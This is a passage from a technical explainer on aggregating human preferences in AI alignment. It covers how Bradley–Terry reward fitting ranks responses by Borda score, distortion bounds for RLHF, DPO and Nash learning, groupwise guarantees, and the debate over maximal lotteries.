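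If all three pairs are equally common in the data, maximum likelihood gives A a reward of 1.26, B 0.63 and C 0. These match neither any single judge's rewards nor the judges' average rewards, which are 2, 1 and 0. Always answering B has a regret of 0.63 under the fitted rewards. Under the judges' own rewards, half of them lose 2 and the other half lose nothing, for an average loss of 1. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe a fitted reward like this as the utility of a "mythical" representative user.

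### Reward fitting ranks by Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's probability of beating a random opponent. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any reward. The fit includes a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a unique solution.

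*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof without the penalty, and traces the central identity back to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Raising the reward of a response a improves the fit as long as a wins more comparisons than the model predicts. At the best fit, the two must be equal:

Borda score of a = the average over responses b of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

Here b may be a itself, which counts as a tie. The right side rises with r(a), so the response with the higher Borda score has the higher reward. This is why the fit gave C the highest reward in the running example, even though C loses to B. When people disagree, a policy with zero regret under the fitted reward therefore always gives the Borda winner.

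If some responses appear in the data more often than others, they count for more as opponents, so the choice of pairs can change the winner. If developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting, the fitted reward ranks responses by Copeland score instead. Restricting the reward model can cause a more serious error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a theorem by Ge and co-workers that, when rewards are linear in known features, the fitted reward can rank one response above another that every judge prefers. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once.

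Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and that distribution satisfies a mild condition. This fails when a few people care strongly about one response. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which seriously harms the few who need it. They further prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

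They also found an effect of hidden context in real data. In one public dataset, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25% of the time. A variant that estimates a range of utilities for each response, and scores it by the low end, reduced the 25% rate to 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the model trained on both.

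### A narrow majority and an intense minority

Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B by 0.1 units of utility, and 49% prefer B to A by 1 unit. On average, B is better by 0.49 · 1 − 0.51 · 0.1 = 0.439.

If everyone always picks the response they prefer, A wins 51% of comparisons. Always answering A is the exact minimax winner, and always answering B loses to it by a margin of 0.02. Fitting a reward gives the same ranking, because with only two responses the majority winner is also the Borda winner. A's fitted reward is 0.04 higher than B's. Both methods therefore choose the response with much lower average utility, and the small margin and reward difference make the two responses look almost equally good.

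The result changes if each person makes Bradley–Terry errors. People who prefer A by 0.1 pick it only 52.5% of the time, while people who prefer B by 1 pick B 73.1% of the time. A's share of wins is

0.51 · 0.525 + 0.49 · 0.269 = 0.40

B now wins 60% of comparisons, so it is both the minimax winner and the response with the higher fitted reward. The errors help because people with weak preferences make more of them, so their choices partly cancel out. As choices become more consistent, they carry less information about how strong the preferences are. B stays ahead until we multiply every utility difference by about 39 before applying the logistic curve. At that point, the people who slightly prefer A pick it 98% of the time.

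### Distortion: the loss in average utility

Gölz and colleagues measure how much utility a method can lose in this way. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means users may get half the average utility they could have had.

Their model has one prompt and a finite list of responses. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and follows a Bradley–Terry model in which reward is R times utility. R is therefore the largest possible difference in reward, as in the earlier bounds (Gölz and colleagues write it as β). It has the same value for everyone, but people's utilities may differ in any way. The main results use the function

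D(R) = (R/2) · coth(R/2)

If there is no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, the results are:

- Nash learning, which returns the minimax winner, has a distortion of exactly D(R).
- No method can guarantee less than D(R) when there are many responses and each person makes only one comparison.
- RLHF, which here means fitting one reward and maximising it, has a distortion greater than D(R) but at most D(R)². For large R, it is at least about R, twice that of Nash learning.
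- DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this model, so it has the same distortion.

| R | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning uses the tanh curve that relates margin to regret under a single reward. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

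tanh(R(u − v)/2) ≤ (R/2) · u − tanh(R/2) · v

The left side is one person's preference function between a response worth u and a response worth v. The right side is linear, so we can average it over people even when they disagree. Let W(π) be the average utility of a policy π, and let π* be the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging gives

ℓ(π, π*) ≤ (R/2) · W(π) − tanh(R/2) · W(π*)

If π is a minimax winner, the left side is at least 0, so W(π*) is at most D(R) · W(π). The proof needs π* to be among the competitors, but π* doesn't have to be the strongest opponent.

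The lower bound comes from populations in which every pair of responses ties. With R = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. Each response then wins half of its comparisons with any other. Every policy is therefore an exact minimax winner and has zero regret under the fitted rewards, which are all equal. But the special response has an average utility of 0.023, while the others have 0.0098. If each person makes only one comparison, the data can't show which response is special.

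In this example, the ratio is 2.34, but the difference is only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility, which comparisons can't determine. Because R is the same for everyone, the model treats people who choose more consistently as caring more, although they may just be more decisive.

### RLHF under a limit on the policy

Developers usually keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues model this as a limit on the KL divergence and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. Nash learning still has a distortion of D(R), whatever the reference policy, the limit or the distribution of comparison pairs. The distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with R.

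An example with three responses, a, b and c, shows why. Let R = 10, and suppose almost everyone gives them utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1 respectively. The remaining 0.02% give b a utility of 1 and both a and c a utility of 0. People prefer a to b 73% of the time, but both nearly always lose to c. Because of its few strong supporters, b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.025% of the time compared with 0.022%). If c appears in the data 100,000 times as often as a or b, comparisons with c determine the fitted rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a.

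Now suppose the reference policy gives a and b equally often and c with a vanishingly small probability. The limit allows the trained policy to choose freely between a and b but keeps the probability of c negligible. RLHF then almost always gives b, whose average utility is 0.0002. Nash learning compares a and b directly and gives a, whose average utility is 0.1.

This example relies on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be under a KL limit when the pairs come from the reference policy, as they often do in practice. They show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any R if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

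When Nash learning uses a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee covers only competitors that are no further from the reference policy than the learned policy is. A heavily penalised policy may meet this guarantee without being much better than the reference policy.

### What an approximate winner guarantees

Most of these theorems concern the exact minimax winner. Gölz and colleagues also bound the loss from a finite sample, but they assume that the algorithm exactly solves the game estimated from that sample. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start from the losing margin instead. If the margin is at most g, the left side of the averaged inequality is at least −g, so

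W(π) ≥ W(π*) / D(R) − 2g/R

Suppose R = 4.6 and the best policy has an average utility of 0.8. An exact minimax winner then has an average utility of at least 0.341, and a policy with g = 0.02 has at least 0.333. Here, people's disagreement could reduce average utility far more than the approximation does. But when the best average utility is about 0.02 or less, the same margin gives no useful guarantee.

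A second bound is much stronger when people mostly agree. Let M be the average utility if everyone could have their own favourite response. Brodkey and colleagues prove that

W(π) ≥ W(π*) − coth(R/2) · g − (D(R) − 1) · [M − W(π*)]

If M is 0.85 in the same example, the policy with g = 0.02 has an average utility of at least 0.71. If everyone has the same favourite and the policy is free to give it, the last term is zero, which leaves the bound on regret under a single reward, divided by R to convert it to utility.

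Both bounds concern the average over the whole population, so a policy can satisfy them while serving one group badly. Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), that can give different groups different mixtures of responses. GLHF bounds the losing margin within every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The number of comparisons it needs scales with the logarithm of the number of groups and inversely with the smallest group's share of the population.

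They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated error-free comparison per person in the training set. For each method, they compared each group's average rating with the rating its best single mixture would get, and recorded the ratio for the group that did worst. This ratio averaged 1.28 for Nash learning, 1.12 for serving a coffee at random and 1.08 for GLHF. In this experiment, Nash learning, which optimises for the whole population, left the worst-off group further from its best mixture than serving a coffee at random did. The researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, so the ratios may be closer together for other groups.

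### The case for maximal lotteries

Supporters of the minimax winner, or maximal lottery, also point to cases where removing a losing option changes the Borda winner but not the maximal lottery's choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. A majority puts blue first, but red is the Borda winner because it gets seven pairwise votes in total and blue gets six. Without green, blue would be the Borda winner. The maximal lottery picks blue with or without green.

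The paper reproduced this with Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, and 2,048 simulated comparisons. After standard RLHF, the model almost always answered red, but it answered blue when green wasn't an option. After self-play with the SPO algorithm, it answered blue in both cases. When the preferences formed an even cycle, the model gave each colour about a third of the time after self-play but settled on one after RLHF. The task had only three one-word answers, so the experiment shows how the two rules differ but not how well self-play would find a maximal lottery over long texts.

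The broader argument uses axioms, properties that any good voting rule should have. Brandl and colleagues give another characterisation of maximal lotteries, based on three properties: consistency when electorates merge, indifference to clones, and choosing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Picking a random voter's first choice satisfies the first two but not the third.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that some deterministic rules also ignore clones and choose Condorcet winners, so a developer who doesn't need consistency across electorates can avoid lotteries.

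These characterisations apply only to exact maximal lotteries, but weaker versions of the properties follow for approximate ones directly from the definition of g:

- If a policy has a losing margin of at most g in each of two electorates, the same holds in the combined electorate, because a competitor's margin there is an average of its margins in the two.
- If a new response is a near-copy of an existing one, and its preference function against every response is within δ of the original's, adding it raises any policy's losing margin by at most δ.
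- If a Condorcet winner beats every other response by at least Δ, a policy with losing margin g gives it with probability at least 1 − g/Δ. For g = 0.01, this is 95% when Δ is 0.2, but there is no guarantee when Δ is 0.01.

The exact lottery is less stable when near-copies appear. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Suppose we add to the running example a copy of A that beats A 50.1% of the time and otherwise does equally well. The copy takes all of A's 2/7 probability. This makes little difference to users if the two texts are nearly identical, and the original lottery is still an approximate winner, with a losing margin below 0.001.

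### The case against

A lottery can give two users different answers to the same question, or give one user different answers on different days. This is harmless for questions about favourite colours but awkward for legal or medical advice. Randomisation also doesn't ensure that minority views appear in the output, because if there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) examines whether a different payoff could fix this, considering games whose payoffs are a function of the preference probabilities. Many such functions still lead to the Condorcet winner when there is one, and many satisfy Smith consistency, which means using only responses from the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. But no smooth function achieves exact preference matching, in which the policy's probabilities reproduce the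 distribution of people's preferences. In the 51/49 example with error-free choices, a matching policy would answer A 51% of the time and B 49%, while the maximal lottery always answers A.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether a worst-case goal suits the training of generative models, since Nash learning assumes an adversarial opponent and is therefore more pessimistic than maximising a reward. The distortion proof partly answers this objection. Because the policy is preferred at least about half the time against every competitor, it also does this well against the one with the highest average utility, even though nobody knows which one that is.

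The most serious objection is that a majority with weak preferences can override a minority with strong ones. Reward fitting doesn't solve this, since it also picks A in the 51/49 example when choices are error-free. No other method that uses one comparison per person can do better than D(R) in the worst case.

More comparisons per person can help. In the example where every pair ties, suppose each person makes two comparisons and their errors are independent. The special response beats two given rivals in 25.6% of cases, while any other response beats the special one and a third response in only 25.0%. With enough data, an algorithm could use this difference to find the special response. Maximal lotteries and reward fitting would still miss it, because they use only the overall win rate for each pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that, under certain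 structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies the related problem of estimating average utility from repeated comparisons when each person's answers are costly to collect.
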